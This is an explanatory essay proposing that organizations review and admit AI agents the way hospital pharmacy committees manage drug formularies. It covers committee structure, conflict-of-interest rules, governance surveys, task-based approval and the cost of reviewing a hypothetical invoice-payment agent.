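# Hospital formulary review as a model for admitting AI agents into organizations

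## What a hospital formulary is, and the proposal to copy it for AI agents

A hospital formulary is the continually updated list of drugs that a hospital makes available, together with the rules for using them. A committee of the medical staff reviews the evidence on a drug, admits it with or without conditions or rejects it, and later checks how clinicians have used it. American hospitals have kept some form of this list since the mid-twentieth century. Since 2020, some doctors, pharmacists and researchers have proposed that hospitals handle artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. The same procedure might help a bank or an airline decide which AI agents may act on its behalf.

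### The list and the process behind it

The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), the professional body for hospital pharmacists, publishes guidelines on managing formularies. *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the formulary from the formulary system. The formulary is the hospital's list of drugs, together with the policies on their use, the decision-support tools and the hospital's own treatment guidelines. The formulary system is the continuing process by which the hospital sets those policies and chooses the drugs that best serve its patients on medical grounds, safety and cost. The pharmacy and therapeutics committee (or pharmacy committee) runs that process.

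An insurer's formulary lists the drugs the plan will pay for, and a patient whose drug is missing from it may have to pay a higher charge or the full price. A hospital's formulary guides treatment, but only for patients in general. Parrish (2018), in *Lecture 2—What Is a Formulary, Anyway?*, gives the example of infections after bowel surgery. The formulary ranks the antibiotics most likely to prevent them, and the clinician judges whether a particular patient is an exception. Many physicians have nonetheless believed that a formulary interferes with their judgment, which is one reason committees need a process for exceptions.

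The early formularies were simple drug lists. Ciccarello and colleagues trace them to lists that the American military drew up as early as the Revolutionary War, while Parrish dates the military lists to the 1940s. Both date hospitals' adoption of the idea to the 1950s. One of its first uses was to let pharmacists dispense an equivalent generic when a doctor prescribed a brand-name drug. Hospitals wrote policies that allowed this, and by the 1960s these policies relied on consent that physicians gave in advance.

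In 1965, Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, began to require that hospitals have a formulary to be eligible for reimbursement, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, began to require an active pharmacy committee. Ciccarello and colleagues write that formularies nevertheless typically remained lists of what the pharmacy had in stock. They became more widely accepted after the 1980s, when researchers began to publish evidence that a well-designed formulary had clinical and economic value, and they grew from lists into a body of policy on how a hospital uses drugs.

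It is harder to say how much the process itself contributes. Parrish, who has sat on and chaired many of these committees, studied hospital formularies in Ohio in 1982. Having a formulary seemed to help a hospital avoid ineffective drugs, but he could not discern any effect from how the committee worked. In 2018 he still thought researchers had neglected how committees make decisions.

### Two decisions about each drug

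In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally decides whether a company may sell a drug, and each hospital then decides whether and how to use it. A hospital's formulary is therefore a subset of the drugs the FDA has approved.

The hospital's decision is worth making separately because it addresses questions the regulator's does not, such as whether the hospital already lists something as good. If a new drug proves equivalent to a listed one, Ciccarello and colleagues recommend choosing on total cost, which includes giving the drug and monitoring the patient as well as the price. The hospital may also need to ask where it has the staff and equipment to use a drug safely. Neuromuscular blockers, which paralyze muscles, are a standard example, since a hospital may list them but restrict them to operating rooms and critical care.

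Committees also review some products that the FDA has not approved, such as herbal supplements. For these, the hospital cannot rely on an earlier FDA decision. These reviews are probably the closer precedent for AI agents, most of which reach buyers without review by any regulator.

In outline, the hospital's part runs as follows:

1. Request. A clinician asks the committee to add a drug. Under the ASHP guidelines the clinician has to complete the application without the manufacturer's representative.
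2. Review. The committee receives a drug monograph, the standard written review of the drug's evidence, safety and cost.
3. Decision. The committee admits the drug, refuses it, or admits it for restricted use, which means with conditions on who may use it, for what, where, or with whose approval.
4. Enforcement. The hospital builds the decision into its electronic health record (EHR), so that a prescriber sees the restrictions while ordering. A clinician who needs an unlisted drug for one patient makes a nonformulary request.
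5. Monitoring. Staff carry out a medication-use evaluation, a planned check of how clinicians actually use the drug, and with what results, against set criteria. For a newly listed drug the guidelines put this at 6 to 12 months after admission.
6. Removal. The committee takes a drug off the list. Among the grounds in UCSF Health's *Formulary Extensions & Changes to Existing Formulary Medications*, the rules of a hospital system in San Francisco, are that nobody uses the drug any more or that it has ceased to be the standard of care.

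### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that acts through software tools to carry out a task, with limited step-by-step instruction. In a hypothetical example, a firm of 5,000 people is considering an agent that would read 2,000 supplier invoices a month and prepare the payments. The agent's sponsor, the person or department that asks for it and will answer for its use, also wants it to release payments under $5,000 on its own. The firm defines an error as a payment prepared for the wrong payee or the wrong amount.

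A predictive model in the same office might estimate, for example, the probability that an invoice is a duplicate, and a clerk would decide what to do about it. A chatbot would answer the clerk's questions. Either can mislead, but a person must act before any money moves. If the sponsor's request is granted in full, the agent will be able to move money itself.

Legal definitions can be too broad to help here. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), defines an AI system by its capacity to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" with varying autonomy. That could cover the invoice agent, the duplicate detector and the chatbot, which pose different problems for a reviewer. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) sets out what governance has to cover once a system acts: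 which tools it may access, which actions need approval, how the organization logs and monitors its activity, and who is accountable when an action causes harm. The underlying model's accuracy does not settle any of these questions.

Some organizations already run so many agents that keeping track of them takes dedicated work. According to Lauren Woods, chief information officer of Southwest Airlines, whose account appears in Atlan's *What Is an AI Agent Registry*, the airline's technology teams had dozens of agents and tools but no shared record of them. The airline has since moved to "a single, governed catalog." Woods says the catalog has significantly reduced duplicated development work but gives no figure, and the remark comes from Amazon Web Services, which offers a registry of this kind.

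In Atlan's description of such a registry, each entry has an owner and a status of draft, pending, approved or deprecated. These labels look much like a formulary's, but they don't specify who moves an agent from pending to approved, or on what evidence. Without those rules, a catalog of agents is roughly at the stage the hospital formulary had reached in 1965.

### From drugs to algorithms

The first software formularies held health apps. In early 2020 patients and doctors could choose from more than 300,000 such apps, most with little evidence behind them. Gordon, Landman and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Beyond validation* that clinicians prescribe apps much as they prescribe drugs, from a "digital formulary" that could have stricter requirements than an app store. Express Scripts, a company that manages drug benefits, had recently announced a digital formulary, and Britain's National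 Health Service had launched a curated library of apps.

Gordon and colleagues also warned that such a list could lead to exclusive deals that push prices up, and that a newer, better app would be unavailable until someone added it. This delay is a bigger problem for AI agents, because a product can fall behind within months.

Public and private insurers have their own versions. Germany temporarily lists some health apps for reimbursement while evidence from real use is collected, an arrangement that *Digital Step Therapy* recommends to American insurers. Coverage in the United States is more scattered. *Coverage Policies, Benefit Routes, and Public Financial Terms for Prescription Digital Therapeutics* (Lakhan, 2026) examined 22 families of treatment software and warns that a label of "covered" or "not covered" can hide differences in scope, distribution and who pays. These schemes mostly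 deal with payment, so an organization worried about what software will do once admitted can borrow Germany's temporary listing, but the hospital formulary is otherwise the better model.

In October 2020, Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte (2020) published the hospital version of the proposal, *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, in the medical journal *JAMA*. They called on health systems to create programs that would oversee these technologies and ensure that hospitals use them safely, effectively and fairly, to the benefit of diverse patient populations. They modeled the programs on the antibiotic stewardship committee, which oversees a hospital's use of antibiotics because overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Antibiotic stewardship is closely related to formulary review, but it focuses on how doctors use drugs that are usually on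 the formulary already. Li and Wang (2021) replied in the same journal the following February, in *Algorithmic Stewardship in Health Care*.

At least one hospital soon set up a broadly similar body. The James A. Haley Veterans' Hospital in Tampa, Florida, approved the charter of its AI committee in July 2021, and *Establishing a Hospital Artificial Intelligence Committee to Improve Patient Care* presents the committee as a model for other hospitals.

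Panch, Duralde and colleagues (2022), in *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI*, made the stewardship idea part of a larger scheme. They expected a central regulator to receive more submissions than it could handle, and they doubted that it could foresee how an algorithm would behave with a particular hospital's patients and practices. They therefore proposed making local oversight the default. The central regulator would handle the riskiest cases: algorithms that run with no clinician reviewing the result, that could seriously harm patients, or that a country plans to use nationwide. They conceded that hospitals could not yet do this work because they lacked trained specialists and clear rules on liability, among other things.

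Panch and colleagues only partly support copying the formulary, because they reject the comparison between AI and drugs. In their view, clinical AI is encoded clinical knowledge, closer to what a doctor knows than to a product. They also point out that a hospital can usually say exactly which patients received a new drug but often cannot say who has had a "dose of AI." The case for local review still holds, since it rests on the number of algorithms and on local conditions. But the objection undermines the assumption that a hospital can track an algorithm with the records it keeps for drugs.

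By 2026 the word "formulary" was being applied to AI. Hashimoto and colleagues, in a white paper for a society of American surgeons, titled one recommendation "Institutional AI formulary and oversight." They propose that a chief health AI officer vet new models, monitor their performance and phase out those that do badly, while other staff check daily use on the wards as clinical pharmacists do for drugs. They describe the officer's duties but say little about the list or the evidence a model would need to get onto it.

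The newsletter AI Health Pulse credits the emergency physician Ömer Atlı with the phrase "shadow formulary" for the AI tools that clinicians use without hospital review. Such unapproved use is more commonly called shadow AI. Fulcher (2026), in *Clinicians wouldn’t ‘just try’ an experimental drug — so why AI?*, argues that AI should have to earn trust as medicines do, through formularies and the tracking of side effects. Fulcher is a pharmacist who works for Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical decision-support software and so has an interest in supplying approved tools.

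Hasan Ahmad of the Parkview health system draws a different lesson in SeamlessMD's podcast notes, *Why deleting EHR alerts is the safest thing you'll do this year*. He says committees discuss which AI tools to let in but neglect which ones to take out, whereas a pharmacy already plans for removal.

All of this is recommendation and opinion, and nearly all of it concerns clinical algorithms. None of it extends the idea to AI agents in organizations generally. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026), by three hospital pharmacists, comes closest. It discusses agents and proposes sorting their functions by clinical risk, with helping to monitor patients at the lower end and starting a treatment or changing a dose at the higher end. But these agents deal with medicines, which a hospital pharmacy already has authority over,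 while a department such as accounts has no pharmacist to fill that role.

Lack of human review is also one of the features for which Panch and colleagues would send a clinical algorithm to the central regulator, and the invented firm's sponsor wants the agent to release payments under $5,000 without it. The firm has no such regulator, so it must judge for itself both whether the agent is fit for use at all and whether it suits this accounts department. It could still approve part of the request, as a hospital does when it lists a drug but restricts it to the operating room. The firm could let the agent prepare payments and have a clerk release them.

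## The committee: members, authority and conflicts of interest

Before the invented firm can approve any part of the sponsor's request, it has to settle who decides. In a hospital, the pharmacy committee makes that decision. Many of the committee's rules are meant to limit the influence of people who sell a drug or have already decided to use it.

### How hospitals set up a pharmacy committee

Ciccarello and colleagues describe the voting members as a representative sample of the organization. They may include physicians and other prescribers, pharmacists, nurses and administrators. Medication safety leaders, informatics specialists and patient advisers may join in a supporting role. In a group with several hospitals, each site needs a fair share of the votes.

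The committee should draw its authority from the bylaws of the medical staff, the organized body of doctors who practice at the hospital. A charter sets the working rules, such as the quorum, the length of members' terms, whether an absent member can delegate a vote and how someone can appeal a decision. The guidelines also suggest roll-call votes, which record each member's position.

Under UCSF Health's *UCSF Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter*, the Executive Medical Board appoints the committee's 15 voting members for two-year terms. Members meet monthly for 85 minutes and must attend at least two-thirds of the meetings. They have at least three days after each meeting to vote electronically. A motion needs the approval of only one-third of the committee, so five members could apparently carry it. The charter has no appeals procedure.

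The committee is a subcommittee of the Executive Medical Board and only makes recommendations to it, which matters because five votes seems a low bar for a whole hospital system. Ciccarello and colleagues likewise leave final approval of medication policies to the leaders of the medical staff. Clinicians therefore make the final decision, rather than the purchasing department.

No committee of this size can be expert in every branch of medicine. UCSF's committee has eight subcommittees, including ones for antimicrobials, cancer drugs, pediatrics and medication safety. Under the ASHP guidelines, such groups only advise the committee. Their specialists work out what a trial means for a particular kind of patient and later explain the decision to colleagues who have to follow it.

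A formulary coordinator keeps the process going between meetings. At UCSF Health, this person draws up the agenda with the chair, circulates the evidence, follows up open questions and tells clinicians what the committee decided. The coordinator therefore has a lot of influence over what the voting members read.

### Conflicts of interest

Any clinician at UCSF may ask for a drug to be added to the formulary, but a drug company's representative may not. An ASHP rule also bars representatives from completing the application, which prevents a company from filling in the form and having a friendly doctor sign it. The requesting clinician and every voting committee member must disclose financial ties to drug companies and insurers.

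Hospitals differ on what members may do after disclosing a conflict. According to Ciccarello and colleagues, some hospitals keep people with conflicts off the committee, while others let them join the discussion but not vote. The UCSF charter contains two versions of the rule. One passage lets a member with a conflict speak and then abstain, and another requires recused members and the physician championing the request to leave for both the discussion and the vote. The stricter version is probably better to copy, since a respected specialist can influence the other members without voting.

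Chren and Landefeld (1994), in *Physicians' Behavior and Their Interactions with Drug Companies*, surveyed physicians at a university hospital about their dealings with drug companies. They surveyed all 40 full-time attending physicians who had asked for a formulary addition between January 1989 and October 1990, along with 80 randomly chosen colleagues who had made no request. Of these 120 physicians, 105 replied.

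The results, published in *JAMA*, are odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of something in two groups, and a value of 1 means the odds are equal.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking company money for symposia or research: requesters against other physicians | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.2 |
| Requesting a company's drug: physicians who had met its representatives against those who had not | 13.2 | 4.8 to 36.3 |
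| Requesting a company's drug: physicians who had accepted its money against those who had not | 19.2 | 2.3 to 156.9 |
| Requests for drugs from companies whose representatives the physician had met, against requests for other companies' drugs | 4.9 | 3.2 to 7.4 |
| Requests for drugs from companies whose money the physician had accepted, against requests for other companies' drugs | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.7 |

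The last two rows show that physicians' requests favored the particular companies they had dealt with. This is evidence against the explanation that physicians who make requests are just more active and meet more people of every kind. The link with meetings is firmer than the link with money. The figure of 19.2 for money has such a wide interval that its size means little, and the interval around 1.7 extends down to no difference.

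The direction of influence is less certain, because a physician who already wanted a drug might have called the company to learn more about it. The study also covered a single hospital, relied on physicians' own reports, and did not show whether the drugs they requested were poor choices. A review published in 2000, *Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry*, also linked meetings with representatives to formulary requests, though it presumably included this study in its evidence.

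A 2017 study gives better evidence on cause, because hospital policies restricted sales visits and doctors did not choose the change themselves. According to Carnegie Mellon University, one of the institutions behind the study, it compared doctors' prescribing before and after the restrictions with that of carefully matched doctors elsewhere. It covered 19 academic medical centers, 25,000 physicians and 262 drugs. WESA's *Restricting Gifts From Pharma Reps May Change Doctors' Prescribing Habits* reports that doctors under the restrictions prescribed the marketed drugs 8.7 percent less often and other drugs about 6 percent more often. This effect on prescribing may not carry over to formulary requests.

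A firm can't ban its managers from meeting software vendors, and wouldn't want to, but it can require the sponsor to write the request, say who first suggested the product, and list any fees, shares, free travel or advisory roles. The drug rules also leave out conflicts of interest that come from an employee's own pay or job, which matter a great deal in a firm. The sponsor's bonus may depend on cutting costs, and the clerks who know the invoices best may expect to lose their jobs to the agent. The sponsor and the clerks should speak to the committee but not vote.

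### What hospitals have built for AI

Well-connected requesters have already been a problem with AI. *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Kim, Boag and colleagues, 2023) quotes one person who described faculty members with both a tie to a company and a leadership post in their department. They bring in the company's technology, and sometimes "we only find out about it later." Some health systems had set up organization-wide committees to prevent such hasty purchases.

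The study came from the Health AI Partnership, a group of American health systems and other organizations that formed in 2022 to improve how hospitals adopt AI. Between April 2022 and January 2023 the researchers interviewed 89 people. Seventy worked at partner organizations, in clinical, technical, operational or regulatory jobs, and the other 19 were outside experts on subjects such as bias and ethics. From the interviews Kim and colleagues drew eight decision points:

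1. Identify a problem and decide how much priority it deserves.
2. Work out what an AI product would need to be a workable part of the solution.
3. Choose measures of success.
4. Design the new workflow.
5. Evaluate safety, effectiveness and fairness in the intended setting before clinical use.
6. Roll the product out and train its users.
7. Monitor it.
8. Update it or take it out of service.

Unlike a formulary request, which normally starts with a drug, this sequence starts with a problem, so the organization can ask whether it needs AI at all. Participants described many cases in which software with simple decision rules would have been enough. The invented firm could ask the same question about its invoices. If most late or wrong payments come from a few suppliers with badly formatted bills, an agent may be an expensive way to fix the problem.

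Participants also said that the people who evaluated algorithms were typically business administrators who didn't know enough about patient care, and that no one was clearly responsible for looking after a tool once it was running. A pharmacy committee is supposed to fill both gaps. Most participants worked for large health systems that had joined a project to improve AI governance, so governance at other health systems may well be worse.

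UC Davis Health in California has published more than most about its committee's work. *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2023) describes an Analytics Oversight Committee that reviews models for clinical decisions and clinical research. Its chairs are the chief nursing informatics officer and the chief research informatics officer. The members include practicing clinicians from several disciplines, biostatisticians, epidemiologists, and staff from operations, information technology and compliance. The committee first considers whether a proposal fits the organization's goals and has the support of the people it affects. Proposals that pass go on to a review of safety, accuracy, fairness and evidence.

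The committee began in March 2021. By the time of the paper (copyright 2022–2023), it had evaluated 20 models and approved 14, some on condition of a successful pilot. It asked data scientists and biostatisticians from a central analytics group to examine 11 of the 14 more closely. It did not advance one proposal because the people concerned did not agree on it, and it withdrew one model over doubts about fairness. Williams and colleagues do not explain what happened to the rest.

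The 70 percent approval rate is hard to interpret because sponsors may have dropped weak proposals before the committee saw them, or the committee may have been lenient. The figures are also the committee's own and come from a time when hospitals were mostly reviewing predictive models. The paper does not mention any conflict-of-interest rules, although some of the 20 models came from commercial vendors.

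Duke Health's framework, as Davis (2026) summarizes it in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, deals with the missing owner by giving every algorithm both a clinical owner and a technical owner. Before an algorithm can influence care, it goes through a silent trial, in which it runs on real work while nobody acts on its outputs. Afterwards it stays on a registry of all the algorithms in use. For the invoice agent, the clinical owner's equivalent would be someone in accounts who answers for wrong payments, while the technical owner would answer for the software. The firm shouldn't let one person hold both jobs, because it would then have nobody to notice when a technical fix creates an accounting problem.

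A committee at CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, ended the system's relationship with the vendor of an AI scribe, software that drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients. CommonSpirit was renegotiating its contract, and the vendor could not meet its requirements on the use of patient data. The committee had 25 members, drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. Doctors were already using the product, which made it harder to refuse than a new one. This is a single episode told by an insider, the system's chief information officer, in the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026).

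### How common the committees are

Davis writes that 84 percent of American health systems have an AI steering committee but only 10 percent keep an automated inventory of the AI they run. The original survey supports less than that, since it covered only 51 organizations. Censinet's *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025) reports the results of the survey, which came from the CHIME Foundation, an affiliate of a professional college for health IT executives. The 10 percent refers to five organizations that used automated monitoring to detect AI features in the products they had, which is not quite the same as keeping an inventory. About half relied on informal discovery, and about half on vendors' release notes.

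In the same survey, only 59 percent of the organizations had a formal, documented process requiring approval before AI was used, so at least a quarter had a committee but no such process. A hospital in that position has the membership of a pharmacy committee without its main power. Ethics specialists sat on only 25 percent of the committees, fewer than legal or risk staff. Meanwhile, 63 percent of the organizations planned to introduce AI agents within 12 months. Censinet sells risk-management software and benefits from the impression that hospitals can't keep up, but the gap is large enough to take seriously even in a small sample.

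Other surveys give different numbers because they count different things. In a Healthcare Financial Management Association survey of 233 health systems in the second quarter of 2025, 70 percent reported some kind of AI governance process, but only 18 percent reported mature AI programs, and those were mostly large systems (Fierce Healthcare, *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*). The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body that writes guidance for hospitals, puts the share with a formal governance framework below 30 percent in its slides *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), but gives no source. So most health systems probably have a committee or something like it, and far fewer have a working process behind it.

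Meanwhile, the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. More than 2,000 hospitals responded each year, so these figures are much more reliable than those about committees.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

The Joint Commission, which made pharmacy committees a condition of accreditation, has now issued guidance on AI, though so far none of it is compulsory. It released *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with CHAI on September 17, 2025 (AHA, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, 2025). The first of its seven elements is a formal governance structure. The guidance recommends that one or more designated people with technical expertise, ideally in AI, lead the work, and that the hospital's board receive regular updates on how staff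 use AI and with what results.

The guidance does not require a separate committee. A hospital may give the job to an existing body, with members from areas such as management, compliance, IT, cybersecurity, safety reporting and clinical work, and people who reflect the needs of patients and staff. The scope is wider than a pharmacy committee's because it includes administrative tools, such as those for billing and scheduling. The governance section has no rule on conflicts of interest. Given what Chren and Landefeld found about requests, such a rule looks like the most important part of the pharmacy model that AI governance has yet to adopt.

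On May 27, 2026, CHAI (2026) released more detailed playbooks on eight subjects, including organizational structure and the management of outside vendors. The structure playbook covers committee design, intake, decision rights and how disputes are escalated. In early June, the Joint Commission opened a voluntary certification program. It certifies organizations and does not validate individual AI products, so a certified hospital can still choose a bad tool (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*).

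Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that the designers of the Joint Commission's AI certification meant it for small rural clinics as well as major systems. Applicants don't need Joint Commission accreditation, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate (*HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI*, 2026). As a founding partner in the Health AI Partnership, it had already worked on AI governance for four years.

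Voluntary schemes tend to attract the organizations that need them least. Kim and colleagues give the example of antibiotic stewardship. The Joint Commission began requiring it for accreditation only in 2017, about 70 years after Alexander Fleming warned of resistance.

### Who would be the pharmacist

A pharmacist on the committee has training that most administrators lack, and normally earns nothing extra if a particular product is added to the formulary. An ordinary firm has no equivalent profession for AI agents, but several of its departments have part of what the job needs.

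The IT department understands the systems an agent would connect to, but it may have chosen the platform the agent runs on and want that choice to succeed. Data scientists can test an agent, but their managers may judge them by how much AI the firm adopts. Security staff are trained in misuse and access, which matters for anything that moves money, but they don't usually know whether an invoice is correct. Procurement staff know contracts but can't be expected to test software. Internal auditors are the closest fit because they are independent and understand payment controls, but if they approve the agent, they will later have to audit their own decision.

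UC Davis suggests a way around this by having the committee vote and a central group of analysts test the models that need a closer look. A firm could likewise employ one or two reviewers under the head of risk, with pay that doesn't depend on how many agents the firm adopts. They would write the standard review of each agent and borrow specialists as needed. For the invoice agent, they would need an auditor who could advise without voting and a clerk who knows which suppliers change their bank details.

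The cost is easier to justify for 20 agents than for one. A small firm might share a reviewer with other firms or pay an outside one, as long as the reviewer takes no money from vendors.

### What authority the committee would have

Accreditors require a hospital to have a formulary committee, and the pharmacy helps enforce the committee's decisions because a doctor can't easily use a drug that the pharmacy doesn't stock. No accreditor will ask whether a firm has a similar committee for AI agents, and an employee can start using an agent through a web browser in minutes.

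The authority of a committee that admits AI agents would have to come from the top of the firm. *Designing AI Governance Structures*, a guide for companies from the University of Technology Sydney, describes two basic choices, the form of the governance body and where its authority sits. The guide adds that firms with mature governance structures report faster adoption and fewer failed projects, though this may be because such firms are larger and better run. Microsoft's *Design a system for AI governance* argues that governance is more likely to change an organization if it reports to the board and has its own money, staff and authority. Microsoft sells AI to the firms it advises, but its advice on reporting matches hospital practice, where the pharmacy committee reports to the leaders of the medical staff.

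The committee would still need a practical way to enforce a written mandate. The firm's nearest equivalent to the pharmacy's stock is its control over contracts and access. CommonSpirit's committee could drop the scribe vendor because the contract was up for renegotiation. The invented firm's committee could deny the invoice agent access to the payment system, without which the agent can't pay anyone. The committee would have much less power over an agent that only summarizes public documents, because that agent needs no such access.

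The firm should also decide in advance who hears appeals. If the sponsor can appeal a refusal to the executive who has promised the savings, the committee's decisions are only advice. A board committee responsible for risk would be a safer choice.

### One committee or several

Some of the health systems that Kim and colleagues studied set priorities for AI centrally, while others let each department decide within common criteria. When departments decided, teams duplicated each other's work, and well-funded departments such as radiology and cardiology could get their problems solved before those in pediatrics or women's health. Participants tended to recommend central expertise and a central group to monitor the tools.

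Davis warns against too much centralization. An academic medical center uses AI in four settings: clinical care, research, education and business operations. Each has its own risks and rules. A program that treats them all alike will be either so strict that researchers and teachers work around it or so loose that clinical tools get too little scrutiny. A firm has the same problem when one committee has to vet both a payment agent and a tool for drafting advertisements.

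Pharmacy committees already use a workable compromise, in which subcommittees give specialist advice and a single committee votes. A single vote also produces a single list, and a department whose request is refused can't try again with a friendlier panel. Nobody seems to have tested whether this arrangement produces better decisions, and Parrish found no effect from how pharmacy committees worked in Ohio. It is at least easy to set up. In the invented firm, a panel of finance and fraud specialists could advise on any agent that touches payments, and the central committee would then vote. The sponsor would answer questions from both and leave the room before either reached a view.

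## What is submitted for review, and what can skip it

Before questioning the sponsor, the firm has to settle exactly what the sponsor wants approved. A drug request names a substance, a strength, a dosage form and an indication (the condition the drug treats). A trial in one city therefore tests the same product that a hospital in another city will stock. A change in one of these details can send the drug back for review. UCSF Health, for example, has its committee consider new formulations of listed drugs and newly approved indications.

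An AI agent has no such natural unit, because what it does depends on its model, its instructions, the tools and data it can reach, its permissions, and how far it may go before a person checks its work. In the invented firm, the model that reads invoices could also argue with suppliers about late deliveries if it had different instructions and access to email. It could send a payment to the wrong bank account if it had permission to edit supplier records. The firm might be able to make either change under the same contract with the model's vendor.

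*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared seven versions of Hyperscribe, an agent that turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's chart. The original and three versions with reworked instructions or structure had median scores of 83 to 84 percent. When the developers updated the underlying models, the median rose to about 95 percent. This suggests that the model matters more than the wording of the instructions, but every version did the same job, so the experiment could not show the effect of giving the agent other powers.

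Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, examined a Stanford model that predicts which patients may die within a year. At the same threshold, it flagged 38 percent of patients in general hospital medicine and 75 percent in inpatient oncology. The cancer patients were probably sicker, so the difference isn't a defect, but in practice the model is a very different tool for a ward that has to act on three-quarters of its patients.

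### Model, product or task

The firm could approve models. It would have only a few to test, it could settle data terms once with each vendor, and Shah and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of model strongly affects quality. But the approval would cover anything anyone built on the model, including an agent that can pay suppliers.

Approving AI agents by product fits the way firms buy software, because the contract and the security review already cover a product. This works for software that does one narrow job, but not for a platform where employees build their own agents, since a single approval could admit hundreds of them.

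Approving an agent for a stated task is the closest match to approving a drug for an indication. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* that an AI tool's value depends on both its performance and the workflow around it, and that an organization can evaluate the combination only locally.

Duke's health system already works this way within a single product. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a platform for searching and summarizing patient records, on which users can set up reusable tasks. The requirements increase with the number of users:

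- For personal use, the clinician has to review the output every time.
- For a limited launch to about 6 to 20 users, a local team evaluates at least 30 runs for accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety, and submits the results for central review.
- For use across the health system, the governance body has to approve the task, and automated checks continue afterwards.

Only two tasks had completed the last stage. Each task has its own identifier and the system logs every run, so Duke can reassess a task after a model change and find the users a defect may have affected.

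Listing agents by task creates many entries, and a loosely worded task can grow to cover more work than intended. "Handling invoices" might come to include chasing suppliers for missing paperwork. The firm should probably still list agents by task, and keep its test results on models and products so that reviewers can reuse them later. A second agent on the same platform would then need tests only of what is new about it.

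### The entry for the invoice agent

For the invented invoice agent, the entry that the sponsor submits might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The vendor's model, identified by exact version number, with automatic updates off |
| Instructions | Version 1, with a record of who may edit them |
| Task | Read 2,000 supplier invoices a month and prepare the payments |
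| Data read | Invoices, purchase orders and supplier records, including bank details; no email or payroll |
| Actions requested | Prepare all payments; release those under $5,000 without a clerk |
| Actions excluded | Adding suppliers, changing bank details, writing to anyone outside the firm |
| Spending limit | Under $5,000 per payment; no monthly total proposed |
| Definition of an error | A payment prepared for the wrong payee or the wrong amount |
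| Sponsor | The head of accounts, with a separate technical owner in IT |
| Review date | Six months after admission |

Writing the request out like this shows that the agent could release almost $10 million a month without anyone's approval if all 2,000 invoices were just under the limit. A limit on each payment does little to contain an error that the agent repeats, so the committee should also ask for a limit on the monthly total.

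The entry also gives the firm something to compare the running agent with. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes tracking the share of agents that operate outside their approved baseline of policy, model, prompt and configuration. A firm can calculate that share only if it has written the baselines down.

### How many agents a firm might have to review

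Estimates of how many agents organizations run vary widely. Salesforce reports an average of 12 per organization, from a survey of 1,050 IT leaders. They answered in October and November 2025, according to Computer Weekly, and expected the number to grow by 67 percent within two years. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that a Fortune 500 company that had approved 300 agents found 18,000 on its computers in August 2026. Microsoft can see more than 500,000 agents in its own corporate systems, according to VentureBeat.

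Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicts that the average Fortune 500 company worldwide will have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Only 13 percent of organizations think they have the right governance for agents. So far, growth has been mostly at large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40 percent of respondents from organizations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent.

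Most of these figures come from companies with something to sell. The 18,000 figure comes from a keynote in which the security company CrowdStrike introduced a product for finding agents. The sources also seem to count different things. An IT leader who answers "12" is probably counting projects the company set up, while a scanner may count the copy of a coding assistant on each laptop. If 5,000 employees have the same assistant with the same permissions, the firm needs only one entry for it.

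### What one review costs

Few organizations have published how many hours a review takes. Lu and colleagues' audit of two predictive models took 115 person-hours over 8 to 10 months and covered only reliability and fairness. People who might run such audits routinely named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as the main obstacles. Stanford also assesses the ethics of its AI tools, and Stanford HEAL-AI describes interviews with 8 to 10 people for each tool.

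The Hyperscribe evaluation was much larger, taking twenty clinicians 919 hours over five months, including training and writing and checking the criteria for 823 cases. Computing cost another $25,334. Most of the clinicians' work had to be done only once, and each new version then cost about $3,600 to test. The company that makes Hyperscribe led this work, and a buyer would normally do less. Still, the figures suggest that a firm should keep its test cases, because they make the second review far cheaper than the first.

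AI may also reduce the hours spent on review. Shah and colleagues estimated that a set of scoring criteria cost about $29.50 when a clinician wrote it and $0.02 when an AI model did. Clinicians found treatment plans especially hard to turn into criteria, so a reviewer should be wary of relying on AI-written criteria for difficult judgments.

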